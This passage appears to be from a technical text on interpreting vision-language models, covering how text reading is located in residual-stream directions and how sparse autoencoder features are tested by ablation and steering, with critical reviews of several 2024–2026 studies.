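Instead of heads, Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Where Vision Becomes Text*, look for directions in the residual stream. They take photographs that contain signs, labels or screens and make a copy of each in which an inpainting model has painted over the writing. For each pair they subtract the copy's activations from the original's. Principal component analysis then finds the directions p₁, p₂ and so on along which these differences vary most. To test the directions, the researchers remove the first N of them from the activation h at every position:

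$$h' = h - \sum_{i=1}^{N} (h \cdot p_i)\,p_i$$

At layer 17 of Qwen3-VL-4B, the first direction accounted for 72.9% of the variance in the differences. As a control, the researchers painted over random boxes that contained no writing. The first direction then accounted for only 12.3%, and removing the directions found this way lowered reading accuracy by 0.1 points. Removing the directions for writing lowered it by as much as 69.6 points, at layer 18.

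The first direction probably reflects the presence of writing, because a position along a single line can indicate how much writing there is but can't easily identify which of a thousand words it is. Removing this direction at layer 17 alone still lowered reading accuracy by 32.0 points. Either reading depends on a signal that writing is present, or the removal also damages something else.

The side effects of removing these directions suggest that how specific they are to writing varies by model. Removing five directions from layers 17 to 19 of Qwen3-VL-4B lowered accuracy on spatial questions only slightly, from 81.5% to 79.5%. The same removal in the 8B version lowered accuracy on general questions about photographs from 72% to 58%. In InternVL3.5-4B, removing a single direction at layer 2 cut spatial accuracy from 69.2% to 25.0%, so that direction can't be specific to writing.

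Steinberg and Gal also report that Qwen3-VL-4B counts objects better after the removal, and they suggest that reading interferes with counting. However, for removal at layer 19, one of their tables gives a gain of 4.8 points and another gives 0.2.

The layers where removal harms reading most differ between models:

| Model | Where image features enter the language model | Most sensitive layers |
|---|---|---|
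| Qwen3-VL-4B | Several early layers | 16–20 of 36 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Several early layers | 8–10 and 25–26 of 28 |
| Phi-4 | The input only | 3–9 of 32 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | The input only | 2–3 of 36 |

The researchers attribute the difference to the way image features enter the model. This is plausible, but the model families also differ in their training and in many other ways. The most sensitive layer also depends on the kind of writing. In Qwen3-VL-4B, it was layer 18 for everyday photographs, layer 30 for a mixed reading benchmark and layer 4 for infographics. The method is less reliable for dense documents because removing their text without disturbing the layout is hard.

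### Where to look for OCR features

LLaVA models receive image vectors only at the input, as Phi-4 and InternVL3.5 do. If they behave similarly, early language layers are a better place to look for OCR features than layer 25, where Zhang and colleagues trained their dictionary. The inpainting study didn't include LLaVA among its five models, so its comparison of images with text-free copies is worth repeating on LLaVA first, with the kind of writing to be studied. The dictionary can then be trained at the layer where removing the difference between the originals and their copies harms reading most and other abilities least. Within that layer, the most promising positions are the patches that cover the writing, because Qwen2-VL takes each character's identity from the character's own patches.

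One can also use the pairs of originals and copies to rank the features, by subtracting each feature's average activation on the copies from its average on the originals. Features that respond to any writing should rank near the top, and their decoder directions may resemble the first direction from the principal component analysis. Features for single words will rank low even if they detect their word perfectly, because a word that appears in 3 of 315 photographs adds less than 1% of the feature's usual activation to the average. A better way to find these features is to print the same word on many different photographs and a similar word on copies of them.

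If a dictionary trained on the residual stream has features only for writing in general, the next step could be to train one on the outputs of the text-reading heads, as Liu and colleagues did in CLIP. A head's output has far fewer dimensions than the residual stream and contains less unrelated information, so features for letters and words may be easier to separate there.

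## Testing a feature by ablation

A label describes what makes a feature fire. To find out whether the model uses the feature, researchers remove its contribution and measure what changes. Suppose LLaVA sees a photograph of a red bus and the question "What colour is the bus?", and a dictionary has a feature labelled "red". The test has five steps:

1. Run the model normally. Record the activation vector x at each token of the SAE's layer and the scores (logits) for the next token.
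2. Compute the quantity that the feature should affect, such as the logit of "red" minus the logit of "blue".
3. Subtract the feature's contribution from x at the chosen tokens, where a is the feature's activation and d its decoder direction:

$$x' = x - a\,d$$

4. Run the remaining layers on x′ and compute the same quantity again.
5. Repeat this for many images and compare the change with controls.

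If the SAE works on activations divided by a constant, the feature's contribution has to be multiplied by that constant before it is subtracted. Otherwise, the ablation will be too weak or too strong.

### What to measure

A logit difference does not change when both scores rise or fall by the same amount. It also remains sensitive when the model is nearly certain, where probabilities barely move. If "red" and "blue" were the only possible answers, a fall in the difference from 6.9 to 5.3 would lower the probability of "red" only from 99.9% to 99.5%.

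However, the difference between "red" and "blue" can stay the same while the model switches to "green", so it is useful to also measure the change in the whole next-token distribution. This is usually done with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only if the distributions with and without the ablation are identical. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) does this to check whether a feature matters only for the task or also affects the model's other predictions.

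### Why the reconstruction error must go back in

An SAE reconstructs x imperfectly, so x = x̂ + e, where x̂ is the reconstruction and e is the error. If we ablate a feature by setting its activation a to zero in the SAE and passing the decoder's output to the next layer, the model loses e along with the feature, because that output is x̂ − a·d.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the logit difference is 2.5 in the original model, 1.3 with the reconstruction spliced in, and 1.2 with the reconstruction minus the feature. Comparing 2.5 with 1.2 suggests that the feature matters a great deal, but 1.2 of the 1.3 lost comes from splicing. Adding the error back solves this:

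$$x' = (\hat{x} - a\,d) + e = x - a\,d$$

*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) edits the patch vectors of a vision encoder this way, for the same reason.

Comparing two spliced runs, one with the feature and one without, also prevents splicing damage from counting as the feature's effect. But the result describes a model already damaged by splicing. When Rajaram and colleagues spliced reconstructions into the text positions of LLaVA-NeXT, its benchmark accuracy fell to near chance, which leaves little accuracy for an ablation to remove. A wider dictionary doesn't remove the problem. According to *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), the error of language-model SAEs shrinks with width towards a constant above zero.

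Zhang and colleagues' ablation procedure passes on the reconstruction without adding the error back. It also sets the feature to zero before TopK selects the 256 largest activations. If the feature would have been among those 256, the next strongest feature takes its place, so the measured effect comes from adding one feature as well as removing another. Subtracting a·d from x avoids both problems.

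### Zero or the mean

Instead of removing a feature completely, one can set it to its average activation ā:

$$x' = x - (a - \bar{a})\,d$$

For a sparse feature, mean ablation and zero ablation are almost the same. If a feature fires on 1% of tokens and its activation averages 12 when it fires, its overall mean is 0.12, so mean ablation removes 11.88·d from a typical active token and zero ablation removes 12·d. Zero is also a normal value for this feature, because it is off on 99% of tokens.

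The choice between zero and mean ablation matters for a feature that is nearly always on. If its mean is 10 and its activation on the bus is 12, zero ablation removes six times as much as mean ablation. The later layers may never have received a vector without this feature, and the output could change for that reason alone. Mean ablation tests whether the activation's excess over its mean affects the output. The mean should come from a varied set of images, since a mean over photographs of red buses would leave most of the "red" feature in place.

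In the LessWrong post *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this*, setting one attention head's output to zero lowered an SAE feature's activation by 57%, while setting the output to its mean raised the activation by 7%. A head's output is rarely zero in normal use, but a sparse feature is usually zero, so the choice between zero and mean should matter less when ablating a sparse feature. For features that fire on a large share of tokens, both results are worth reporting.

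### Every token or only the object's patches

Removing the feature at every token measures its total effect at that layer. In the language layers, this can include an effect on how the model processes the question, since a "bus" feature may fire on the word "bus" in the prompt.

Removing the feature only on the patches that show the bus tests whether the model uses the information stored there. *From Activation to Intervention* limits its edits to selected patches because editing all of them may change unrelated parts of the image. But a narrow edit can miss information about the bus in other tokens, which may include a high-norm token in the sky or text tokens that have already attended to the image.

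It helps to ablate the feature in three ways: at every token, only at the object's patches, and everywhere except those patches. If only the first has a large effect, the model probably has copies of the information in both places and can use either one. Zeroing all image tokens is a less specific test because it shows only that the model depends on something at those positions.

Researchers can also alter the image itself. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) blurs the patch linked to a feature, or the 3 × 3 block around it, and compares the effect on an aircraft classifier with the effect of blurring random patches. In a separate test, it suppresses the feature. If blurring the patch changes the classifier's answer but suppressing the feature doesn't, the answer depends on that part of the image, but other features may carry the information.

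### Ranking features with gradients

Exact ablation is too slow for ranking thousands of features, so it helps to start with the gradient estimate that Zhang and colleagues used on the Bolivia question. Let m be the logit difference and ∇m its gradient with respect to x. The product d·∇m is the rate at which m changes as the feature's activation changes, so removing the feature should change m by about

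$$\Delta m \approx -a\,(d \cdot \nabla m)$$

In an invented example, the "red" feature has an activation of 12, the gradient along its direction is 0.15, and the logit difference between "red" and "blue" is 2.5. Ablating the feature is predicted to lower the difference by 12 × 0.15 = 1.8, to 0.7. When the model is actually run with the feature ablated, the difference falls by 1.4, to 1.1. The estimate correctly identifies the feature as important but overestimates its effect by 29%. The model would still answer "red", so the feature contributes to the answer but is not solely responsible for it.

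The estimate is too high because the gradient is 0.15 only at the starting point. If the gradient falls steadily to 0.083 as the activation falls to zero, it averages about 0.117, and 12 × 0.117 gives the correct fall of 1.4. *SAGE* (2024) recommends integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient over several intermediate activations in this way. It also helps when the starting gradient is close to zero and the simple estimate would miss the feature.

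The simple estimate for all features needs one forward pass and one backward pass. To obtain the gradients without splicing damage, *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* replaces x with

$$\tilde{x} = x + \hat{x} - \mathrm{sg}(\hat{x})$$

where sg, short for "stop gradient", makes the software treat its input as a constant. The last two terms cancel, so the model computes exactly what it did before, but the gradients still pass through the SAE's features.

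Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, checked such estimates against actual ablations on four combinations of model and SAE. Among single features whose removal had any effect, the gradient predicted the correct direction of change in 91–97% of cases, while linear probes on the feature activations did so in only 17–35%. Features that best separate images with and without a bus may therefore be poor candidates for ablation, and it is worth ranking features by gradient too. The gradient can still be wrong about the size of the effect, so the top candidates need to be ablated to measure it.

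### Controls

Removing any large vector from the activations may change the answer, so the most important control is to ablate other features that are active on the same tokens and contribute vectors of similar length. This length is a·‖d‖, the activation times the norm of the decoder direction. With 20 such controls, a feature with no special role would have the largest effect of the 21 about 5% of the time.

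Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, used a similar control in two language models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They selected features whose decoder directions favour a group of related words, such as "cold", "frozen" and "freezer". They removed each feature on the prompt that activates it most and measured the change in the logit of the word it favours most. The control was a feature from the same layer that favours no such group, fires at the same position and has a decoder norm within 5% of the selected feature's. Depending on the layer, the median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for the selected features and 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls.

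The gap is large, but the comparison favours the selected features. Each selected feature was ablated at its peak activation, while its control only had to be active. Liu and Deng did not match the two activations. If a selected feature has an activation of 12 and its control has one of 0.5, the ablation removes a vector 24 times as long. They also measured the effect on the selected feature's own word, which the control had no reason to affect. The KL divergence is fairer on this second point because it covers all words. Its median was 0.02 to 0.38 for the selected features and 0.0001 to 0.005 for the controls, so the gap doesn't depend on the choice of word.

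Images without the concept are a second control, but they are informative about the feature only when it fires by mistake, for example on an orange van. If the "red" feature is off on every token of a photograph of a blue bus, then a = 0, x′ = x, and the output can't change. This case is a useful check of the code, because any change would mean that the reconstruction error has not been added back, but it provides no evidence about the feature. Subtracting 12·d from the blue bus's activations anyway would push the feature's activation below zero, which is a form of steering.

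The last control is to ask questions that the feature shouldn't affect. Removing a feature for red shouldn't change the model's answers about how many people are in the photograph or whether it shows a bus. It should also change the answers to other questions about red, such as which of two cars is red. If removing it changes only the answer to "What colour is the bus?", the feature may help the model produce the word "red" rather than recognise the colour.

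### Features that matter but show no effect

A model can use a feature even when removing it does not change the output, most commonly, it seems probable, because another feature carries the same information. If two features both encode the colour of the bus and the model needs only one of them, removing either has no effect, while removing both might lower the logit difference by 1.4. Ablating groups of features with similar decoder directions can reveal this duplication if the joint effect is much larger than the sum of the separate effects.

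Copies of the feature's information can also be at other tokens or in the reconstruction error. The LessWrong post *what is the functional role of sae errors* describes how circuit studies treat this error as a separate "error node". Adding the error back keeps the effect of losing it from being mistaken for an effect of the ablation, but it also preserves anything the dictionary failed to capture. An L1 penalty makes this worse because it shrinks the SAE's activations. If the true strength of "red" is 12 and the SAE gives 11, subtracting 11·d leaves 1·d in the vector.

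Because of these possibilities, a null result for one feature is weak evidence that the model does not use the concept. If ablating the "red" feature at every token changes nothing, the next steps are to ablate related features together and to try an earlier layer.

### Effects that come from general damage

The opposite mistake is to credit a feature with an effect that comes from disrupting the model. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) reports an extreme case in π0.5, a model that controls robots. Removing a single top-ranked feature in one part of the model lowered the success rate by about 96 percentage points. The same thing happened with each of the top three features under several ranking methods, so the results don't show what each feature does.

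Milder damage is harder to notice. Suppose removing the "red" feature lowers the model's confidence in all its answers. The logit difference between "red" and "blue" will shrink for a red bus, as expected, but so will the model's confidence about the number of people in the photograph. More specific damage can also be misleading. If the decoder directions of "red" and "bus" have a cosine similarity of 0.3, subtracting 12 units of "red" also lowers the vector's component along "bus" by 3.6.

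A broader check is to measure how many of the model's output scores change. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) did this in a language model by ablating one feature at a time. It subtracted the median change at each token, since a shift common to all scores doesn't affect the probabilities. On a scale where 100% means all scores change equally, most of the dictionaries' features scored 10–14%, while single coordinates of the residual stream scored about 60%. Feature ablations were therefore more selective, but a feature that affects few words can still have the wrong label.

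### Whether the effect survives retraining

When removing a feature changes a model in some way, a dictionary retrained from another random seed may or may not contain a feature whose removal has the same effect. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether it does on two image encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP.

Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings and sampled 128 features from each SAE. A matching algorithm paired the features of every two SAEs one to one, making the total cosine similarity of their decoder directions as high as possible. With four partners for each of the 640 sampled features, this gave 2,560 pairs per setting. Li then removed a feature, separately removed its match, and compared the resulting changes in the encoder's output on 500 images that had not been used for training. If δ is the change from removing the feature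 and δ′ the change from removing its match, the output error is

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}$$

with both sums running over all images. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25. For changes of equal size, this allows an angle of about 29 degrees between them. A match whose removal has the same effect at half the strength just passes.

| Encoder and layer | Features in the SAE | Active per token | Pairs that pass | Features that pass in all four other SAEs |
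|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 304 of 2,560 (12%) | 50 of 640 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 1,057 of 2,560 (41%) | 211 of 640 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 1,790 of 2,560 (70%) | 368 of 640 |

The effect of an ablation often persists after retraining, but in two of the three settings it does not for most pairs. The counts were nearly the same on 500 fresh images. The passes are very unlikely to be due to chance, because no pair passed when Li shuffled the matches among the trained features, or when the second SAE had random decoder directions that stayed fixed during training.

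The settings differ in several ways, so we can't tell from the table what makes features stable. A cleaner comparison starts from the setting on which Li designed the test, DINOv2 layer 11 with 6,144 features. There, 41% of pairs passed, and halving the number of features raised this to 70%. A wider dictionary may have more equally good ways to divide up the same activations. More varied data might also produce dictionaries that agree better, since Li trained each SAE on only 4,000 images and went over the DINOv2 tokens about 80 times.

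Most failures came from features with no close counterpart. Li also compared encoder directions, which determine what a feature responds to, and called a match strong if both cosine similarities exceeded 0.7 and weak otherwise. No weak match passed in any of the three settings. At DINOv2 layer 6, 2,048 of the 2,560 matches were weak, and 208 of the 512 strong matches also failed.

Feature splitting could explain the failures if one feature in the first SAE corresponded to several in the second. Li tested this by replacing the match with a weighted sum of all the second SAE's features, fitted to reproduce the original feature's contribution. The number of passes rose only from 304 to 345 at DINOv2 layer 6, and by similar amounts in the other settings. The second SAE must represent most of the same information, because these SAEs explain about 90% or more of the variance, but it apparently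 divides that information differently, in a way that a fixed weighted sum can't undo.

Running the later layers for every pair is slow, so Li also looked for a quicker check. It uses three numbers: the cosine similarity c of the decoder directions, the cosine similarity ρ of the two features' activations across tokens, and the ratio r of the activations' overall sizes. The squared difference between the two contributions, relative to the first, is then

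$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

With c = 0.95, ρ = 0.9 and r = 1, the result is 0.29, so even this similar pair is slightly over the limit of 0.25. The check disagreed with the full test on only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, and at DINOv2 layer 6 it took about a hundredth of the time. Li added it after seeing the main results, but it did nearly as well on new images and on a second sample of features. It can still be wrong, as it was for one pair whose difference was 0.178 at the SAE's layer but 0.451 at the output, on images not used to select the pair.

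Li had also planned to test whether features that pass keep their meaning, but could name fewer than one in ten of the sampled features from the object annotations. Of the 30 pairs that failed the test and had names for both features, 29 had matching names. This suggests that two dictionaries can each have a "bus" feature whose removal affects the encoder differently.

The study has no language model and compares output vectors, not answers. A pair that fails could still change LLaVA's answer in the same way, and a pair that passes could change it differently if the answer depends on a small part of the vector. Li also sampled features at random. Researchers usually pick strongly active ones, which Papadimitriou and colleagues found to be more stable across seeds. The 12–70% range is therefore not an estimate for published features.

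The test is easy to adapt to a particular claim, such as Stevens and colleagues' finding that removing the "blue feathers" feature changes a classifier's prediction from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker. One would train a second SAE from another seed, find the feature that matches "blue feathers", remove it from the same photographs and see whether the classifier makes the same mistake.

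## Testing a feature by steering

Steering can add a feature to inputs where it is absent, while ablation can test a feature only where it fires. If LLaVA describes a bus after someone raises a "bus" feature on a photograph of an empty road, then adding the feature's direction is enough to make the model describe a bus. The model still may not rely on that feature when it sees a real bus, which is what ablation tests.

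### Clamping a feature and adding its direction

Clamping fixes the feature's activation a at a chosen value α. With x and d as in the ablation formulas, the new vector is

$$x' = x + (\alpha - a)\,d$$

The alternative is to add the direction and leave the existing activation in place:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,d$$

Clamping a feature to a value and adding that value have the same effect on tokens where the feature is off. Where the feature is already active, they can have opposite effects. If its activation a is 12, clamping to 5 removes 7 units of the feature, while adding 5 raises it to 17. Clamping to zero ablates the feature, and clamping to a negative number gives it an activation that a ReLU dictionary can't produce.

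These formulas keep the SAE's reconstruction error in the vector. Pach and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues instead pass on only the decoder's output, so part of any change in the answer may come from replacing the vector with its reconstruction. Zhang and colleagues also clamp the feature before the TopK selection, as in their ablations. If α is too small to be among the k largest activations, TopK sets the feature to zero, so the clamp has no effect on tokens where the feature was already off.

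Because dictionaries scale their activations differently, a useful unit of strength is the highest activation the feature reaches on ordinary images, so that a strength of 1 corresponds to the most bus-like photograph in the dataset. The test then has five steps:

1. Collect images without the concept, and questions that allow it in the answer without suggesting it, such as "What is in this picture?"
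2. Run the model without steering. If the method splices in the reconstruction, also run it with the reconstruction alone.
3. Steer at several strengths, for example from a quarter of the natural maximum to eight times that maximum.
4. Score each answer twice, once for whether the concept appears and once for whether the answer is coherent and still correct about the rest of the image.
5. Repeat the sweep with other features and with random directions of the same length.

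An answer that repeats "bus" forty times gets the top score for the concept but zero for coherence. The share of answers that pass both tests at each steering strength is therefore more informative than either score alone.

### Why one striking example proves little

Published steering examples are often the best of a large search. Zhang and colleagues report in their supplement that they steered all 5,000 features in their sample and selected interesting cases. If 1% of steered stories matched their feature's label by chance, this search would yield 50 impressive examples. An open-ended prompt such as "Tell me a story about Alice and Bob" also makes it easy to find a match after the fact.

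In some of their examples, a feature's label correctly describes the images that activate it but doesn't predict the effect of steering. One feature fires on pictures of chairs, but clamping it produced a story about a chairman. Clamping another, for keys, produced a story about developing analytic software. The SAE is at layer 25 of 32, fairly close to the output, so steering with these features may make words like "chair" and "key" more likely in any of their senses.

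Only a sweep over steering strengths can show whether a feature has the same effect at ordinary activations as at extreme ones. Suppose the model describes a bus on the empty road when "bus" is at eight times its natural maximum. If it also does so at a strength of 1, an ordinary activation of the feature is enough to make the model describe one. If it doesn't, the result only shows how the model responds to a vector that no photograph would produce.

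### Inserting pencils, suppressing knives and laptops

In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach and colleagues steered CLIP's encoder and observed the effect in LLaVA-1.5-7B. They trained a dictionary of 65,536 features on patch vectors from layer 22 and clamped one feature at every patch, without changing the projector or the language model.

In one demonstration, the researchers gave LLaVA a white image and the instruction "Write me a short love poem". The unsteered poem mentioned the colour white. As they steered more strongly with a feature whose top images show pencils, the poem took on attributes of pencils, and at the highest strength it was only about pencils. Features for polka dots, shipwrecks and rainbows had a similar effect on the titles of imaginary scientific articles.

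Negative values had the opposite effect. In a photograph of a cutting board with knives and strawberries, lowering the "knife" feature made LLaVA first describe the knives as wooden utensils and then stop mentioning them. In a second photograph, lowering the laptop feature made it describe a laptop as a computer monitor and then omit it. LLaVA still mentioned the strawberries and board in the first photograph and a pencil holder in the second, so the effect was fairly specific in these two images. However, a negative clamp also subtracts the feature's direction from patches that contain no laptop, so clamping to zero is a better test of whether LLaVA needs the feature to recognize one.

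For a larger test, the researchers asked "What is shown on the image? Use exactly one word." and clamped features to 100, one at a time. They used CLIP to measure the similarity between the answer and the 16 images that activate the feature most:

| Images | Features | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| One white image | 1,000 | 0.212 | 0.259 |
| 1,000 ImageNet photographs | 10 | 0.211 | 0.263 |

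For comparison, the similarity between an ImageNet photograph and its own class name averages 0.283, and with a random class name it averages 0.185. There are two ways to express the rise on the white image:

$$\frac{0.259-0.212}{0.212} \approx 22\%, \qquad \frac{0.259-0.212}{0.283-0.185} \approx 48\%$$

The raw score rises by 22%. As a share of the range between the two bounds, the rise is 48%, which is easier to interpret because even a mismatched word scores 0.185. The paper reports the 22% figure and mistakenly describes it as taking the range into account. For the ImageNet photographs, the rise is 25% in the raw score and 53% as a share of the range.

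Results from the white image alone would be weak evidence. If LLaVA's unsteered answer is "white" or "nothing", naming almost any object could make the answer more similar to a set of photographs. The ImageNet results help rule this out, because the unsteered model already had objects to name and the similarity still rose by about as much, but they cover only ten features. Comparing each steered answer with another feature's top images would be a direct control for the other 990.

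We also can't tell from an average how many features worked. If each successful feature raised the similarity from 0.212 to 0.283 and each failure left it unchanged, about two-thirds of the features would have to succeed for the average to be 0.259. The real proportion could be quite different. The sample may also over-represent features that steer well, because the researchers took the first 1,000. In a Matryoshka dictionary, these belong to the first group, which training pushes towards broad, generally useful features. And a one-word answer can't show whether a clamp of 100 would make a longer answer incoherent.

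### Why only 11 of 100 features worked in LLaVA-NeXT

Zhang and colleagues had much less success with a white image, where steering changed LLaVA-NeXT's answer for only 11 of 100 object features. They counted any change in the answer, so the number of answers that named the right object may be lower.

The choice of measure can't explain the gap. If 11% of the features that Pach and colleagues clamped had worked perfectly, raising the similarity to 0.283, and the rest had done nothing, the average would have risen by only 0.11 × 0.071, or about 0.008. It actually rose by 0.047, about six times as much.

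The layer is a more likely reason. All the image information LLaVA receives passes through the encoder, so a feature added there reaches all the language layers. At layer 25, only seven layers remain, and Rajaram and colleagues found that image positions in another LLaVA-NeXT model have little influence on its descriptions by then. The weak influence of image positions can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang and colleagues clamped the features at every token, including the text.

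The strength of the clamp may also matter. The paper gives a value of 50 for some of its stories but none for the white-image test. If the value was too low for TopK to keep, the answer would not change, which is what the researchers saw for 89 features. They suggest two other reasons, that the effect depends heavily on the prompt and that other features can inhibit it.

In the same test, GPT-4o rated the relevance of steered answers at 6.36 out of 10, against 2.02 for a random selection. But these were selected cases, so they show that some features steer well but not how many do. To settle the disagreement, one could train dictionaries on the encoder and several language layers of the same LLaVA model, find features for the same objects in each, and count correct answers over the same range of relative strengths.

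### Steering to reduce invented objects

Researchers also use steering to improve a model's answers. Benchmark scores can improve even if a feature's label is wrong, so a better score supports the label only if the label predicted which answers would change, as it did when VISTA's "cat" direction removed cats from descriptions.

Zhang and colleagues clamped features irrelevant to the question on 100 examples from HallusionBench. Nine answers got better, two got worse and 89 stayed the same. If clamping were equally likely to improve or worsen an answer, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 7% of the time. Even if the gain is real, the features' labels can't explain it. The result also weakens the case that the "Barcelona" feature improved the Bolivia answer because it represents text.

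The methods SAVE and SSL use SAE features to stop models from describing things that aren't in the image. SAVE selects features linked to processing visual information, according to *Dr. No* (Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026). *NeuronEye* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes both methods as finding directions related to hallucination and suppressing them throughout the answer. Each method chooses its features in advance and uses the same set for every question.

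Judging such a method also requires counting the real objects it leaves out. Suppose a model names ten objects in a photograph, two of them invented, and after steering names five, one of them invented. The number of invented objects has halved, but only because the description is shorter. A feature that makes the model cautious would produce this result even if it had nothing to do with vision.

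### Steering a model to decline unanswerable questions

A question such as "What colour is the bus?" has no answer if the photograph shows an empty road. Hasanov and colleagues looked for features that make LLaVA-1.6 Mistral 7B, a version of LLaVA-NeXT, decline such questions. They used Rajaram and colleagues' published dictionaries, which have 32,768 features per layer.

To find the features, they took 5,000 questions with answers and built 20,000 without, for example by pairing a question with the wrong image or asking about an absent object. Every question was multiple-choice, with "Unanswerable" among the options. They kept only the examples where the model chose correctly and compared activations at the last token of the prompt. The features that differed most between the two groups became the abstention features A and the commitment features C. The steering vector uses the top three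 of each, with every direction scaled to length 1:

$$v = \alpha\Big(\sum_{j \in A}\bar d_j - \sum_{j \in C}\bar d_j\Big), \qquad x' = x + g\,v$$

The gate g, a number between 0 and 1, reduces steering on questions that look answerable. It depends on u, the average activation of the abstention features at the last prompt token:

$$g = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u-\tau)/T}}$$

The researchers set τ halfway between the average u for unanswerable examples and the average u for answerable ones, and T to a quarter of the difference between those averages. A typical unanswerable question therefore gets g = 0.88 and a typical answerable one gets 0.12.

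They tested the method on two benchmarks. The main score on UNK-VQA is the harmonic mean of accuracy on answerable and unanswerable questions, which is low if either accuracy is low. MM-UPD pairs each answerable question with an unanswerable version and requires the model to get both right. All figures are percentages, and the last column averages the three parts of MM-UPD.

| Method | Answerable | Unanswerable | Harmonic mean | MM-UPD |
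|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 37.5 | 33.2 | 35.2 | 38.4 |
| Instruction to abstain | 6.1 | 93.8 | 11.5 | 46.8 |
| Threshold on the answer's log-probability | 31.1 | 44.8 | 36.7 | 48.1 |
| Steering with random SAE features | – | – | 35.6 | 38.1 |
| Steering without a dictionary | 33.1 | 45.2 | 38.2 | 40.3 |
| Steering with selected features | 31.5 | 50.3 | 38.7 | 44.4 |
| Selected features and instruction | 4.0 | 95.8 | 7.6 | 49.2 |

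Random features had almost no effect, so the gain depends on which features the researchers chose. The evidence that the dictionary was necessary is weaker. On UNK-VQA, steering without a dictionary scored only half a point lower, and that score is within the 95% interval for the selected features (38.0 to 39.5). On MM-UPD, the dictionary's advantage is larger, but a simple threshold on the model's confidence did better than either kind of steering.

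An even simpler alternative is to add a constant to the score of the "Unanswerable" option. This method has a harmonic mean of 36.3 with a constant of 1 in the main comparison, and 38.0 with a constant of 2 in the appendix. Choosing the constant by its test result slightly overstates the method's performance, but the selected features score only 0.7 points higher than this method, which doesn't change the activations.

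The gate complicates the comparison because it uses the abstention features to detect unanswerable questions, and the vector then uses the same features to change the answer. Adding a constant scaled by the same gate to the "Unanswerable" score, instead of applying the vector, would show whether the features are good for steering or mainly for detection.

Raising the steering strength α from 1 to 7 on UNK-VQA steadily increased accuracy on unanswerable questions from 38.1% to 54.4%, but reduced accuracy on answerable ones from 35.7% to 29.5%. The harmonic mean of the two peaked at α = 5 but varied by only half a point between 3 and 7. On MM-UPD, where the researchers steered an earlier layer, the best α was 2. A strength that works on one benchmark may therefore be wrong for another.

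To test whether the features represent abstention in general or only the word "Unanswerable", Hasanov and colleagues reworded that option in two ways. They report gains of 3.3 to 3.6 points for all three wordings, but the printed accuracies for "The image does not provide enough information" don't match the printed harmonic means. The accuracies without steering, 32.9% and 46.1%, have a harmonic mean of 38.4, and those with steering, 25.6% and 63.0%, have a harmonic mean of 36.4. If the accuracies are right, steering lowered the harmonic mean for this wording, which casts doubt on the claim that the features are independent of the wording.

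The method also worked on a newer model, Qwen3.5-2B, where it raised the harmonic mean on UNK-VQA from 19.5 to 39.6. Prompting the model to check whether its own answer was correct, and rejecting answers that failed this check, reached 38.3.

### Steering CLIP without labels

Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, use an SAE to improve CLIP's image classification without choosing any particular feature. Their method, VS2, strengthens all the features that are active on an image. It computes the features c of the final CLS vector, multiplies them by γ, and takes the difference between the two decoded vectors:

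$$v = \big(W_{dec}\,\gamma c + b\big) - \big(W_{dec}\,c + b\big) = (\gamma - 1)\,W_{dec}\,c$$

It then adds λv to the original vector x and restores the original length. Since W_dec c is the reconstruction minus b, it equals x − b + ε, where ε is the reconstruction minus x. Before the length is restored, the result is therefore

$$x + \lambda v = x + \lambda(\gamma-1)(x - b) + \lambda(\gamma-1)\,\varepsilon$$

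The bias b is close to the average activation vector, so VS2 mostly moves each image further from the average image, which exaggerates whatever makes it unusual. If the SAE were perfect, ε would be zero and the features would drop out of the formula. One could get the same effect without a dictionary by subtracting the average from x.

VS2 gained 3.45 points over unsteered CLIP ViT-B/32 on CIFAR-100, 0.93 on a set of bird species and 1.50 on Tiny ImageNet. With ViT-B/16, which cuts images into smaller patches, the gain on CIFAR-100 was 4.12 points. These gains do not test whether a "bus" feature represents buses, because VS2 would work the same way if every label in the dictionary were wrong. A control that moves images away from the plain average would show whether the dictionary contributes anything.

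Replacing the CLS vector with its reconstruction lowered ViT-B/32's accuracy by 2.85 points on CIFAR-100 and by 20.31 points on Tiny ImageNet. Adding the steering vector to the original activation instead avoids most of this loss.

VS2 can still reduce accuracy if the SAE reconstructs the images poorly. Chatzoudis and colleagues trained one SAE on three datasets and applied it to other datasets. On photographs of aircraft, steering lowered accuracy from 24.87% to 18.57%. They skip steering when an image's reconstruction error is above a threshold, which they set without using labels. With a strict threshold, this left all the aircraft photographs unsteered and restored the original accuracy. The same check would be useful before steering any single feature on unfamiliar images.

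### Letting the question choose the features

Yan and colleagues' method, NeuronEye, selects features based on the question. For example, a question about a person's clothes should activate features for people and clothing. The SAE encodes activations at image positions in layer 8 of the language model. A separate model labels the features, and the researchers sort them into 64 groups by label meaning.

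NeuronEye uses a small trained network to select the groups relevant to the question. It then finds the patches where those groups are most active, and uses other trained components to adjust the features and feed the result back into those patches. At layer 20, it also weakens the directions along which the visual tokens vary most, so that the emphasis doesn't obscure weaker details.

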